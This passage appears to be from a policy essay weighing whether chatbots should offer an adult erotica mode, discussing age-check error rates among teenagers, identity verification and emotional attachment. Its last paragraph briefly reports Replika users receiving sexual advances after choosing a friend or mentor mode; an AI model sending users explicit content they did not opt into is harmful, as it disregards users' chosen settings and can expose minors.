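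The case for restriction is more convincing for children. Suppose ten million teenagers use a service and its age check mistakes 5% of them for adults. An adult mode that opened automatically to users classed as adults would be available to half a million of those teenagers. Teenagers also have a reason to try to be misclassified.

Defenders of adult material can answer that the service does not have to guess users' ages, because it could keep the adult mode off until users prove their age. The minors who still got access would mainly be those who borrowed an adult's account or documents. Adults would lose some privacy, since they would have to link their identity to a request for erotica. That loss seems acceptable for an optional feature, provided the company does not keep the documents.

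The evidence on emotional attachment is too limited to settle whether chatbots should offer erotica to verified adults. People can also become attached to a chatbot that never writes anything explicit, so banning erotica would not remove that risk. Replika users complained of sexual advances even after choosing a friend or mentor, so a company that wants to sell an adult mode should first show that people who leave it off do not receive explicit material.
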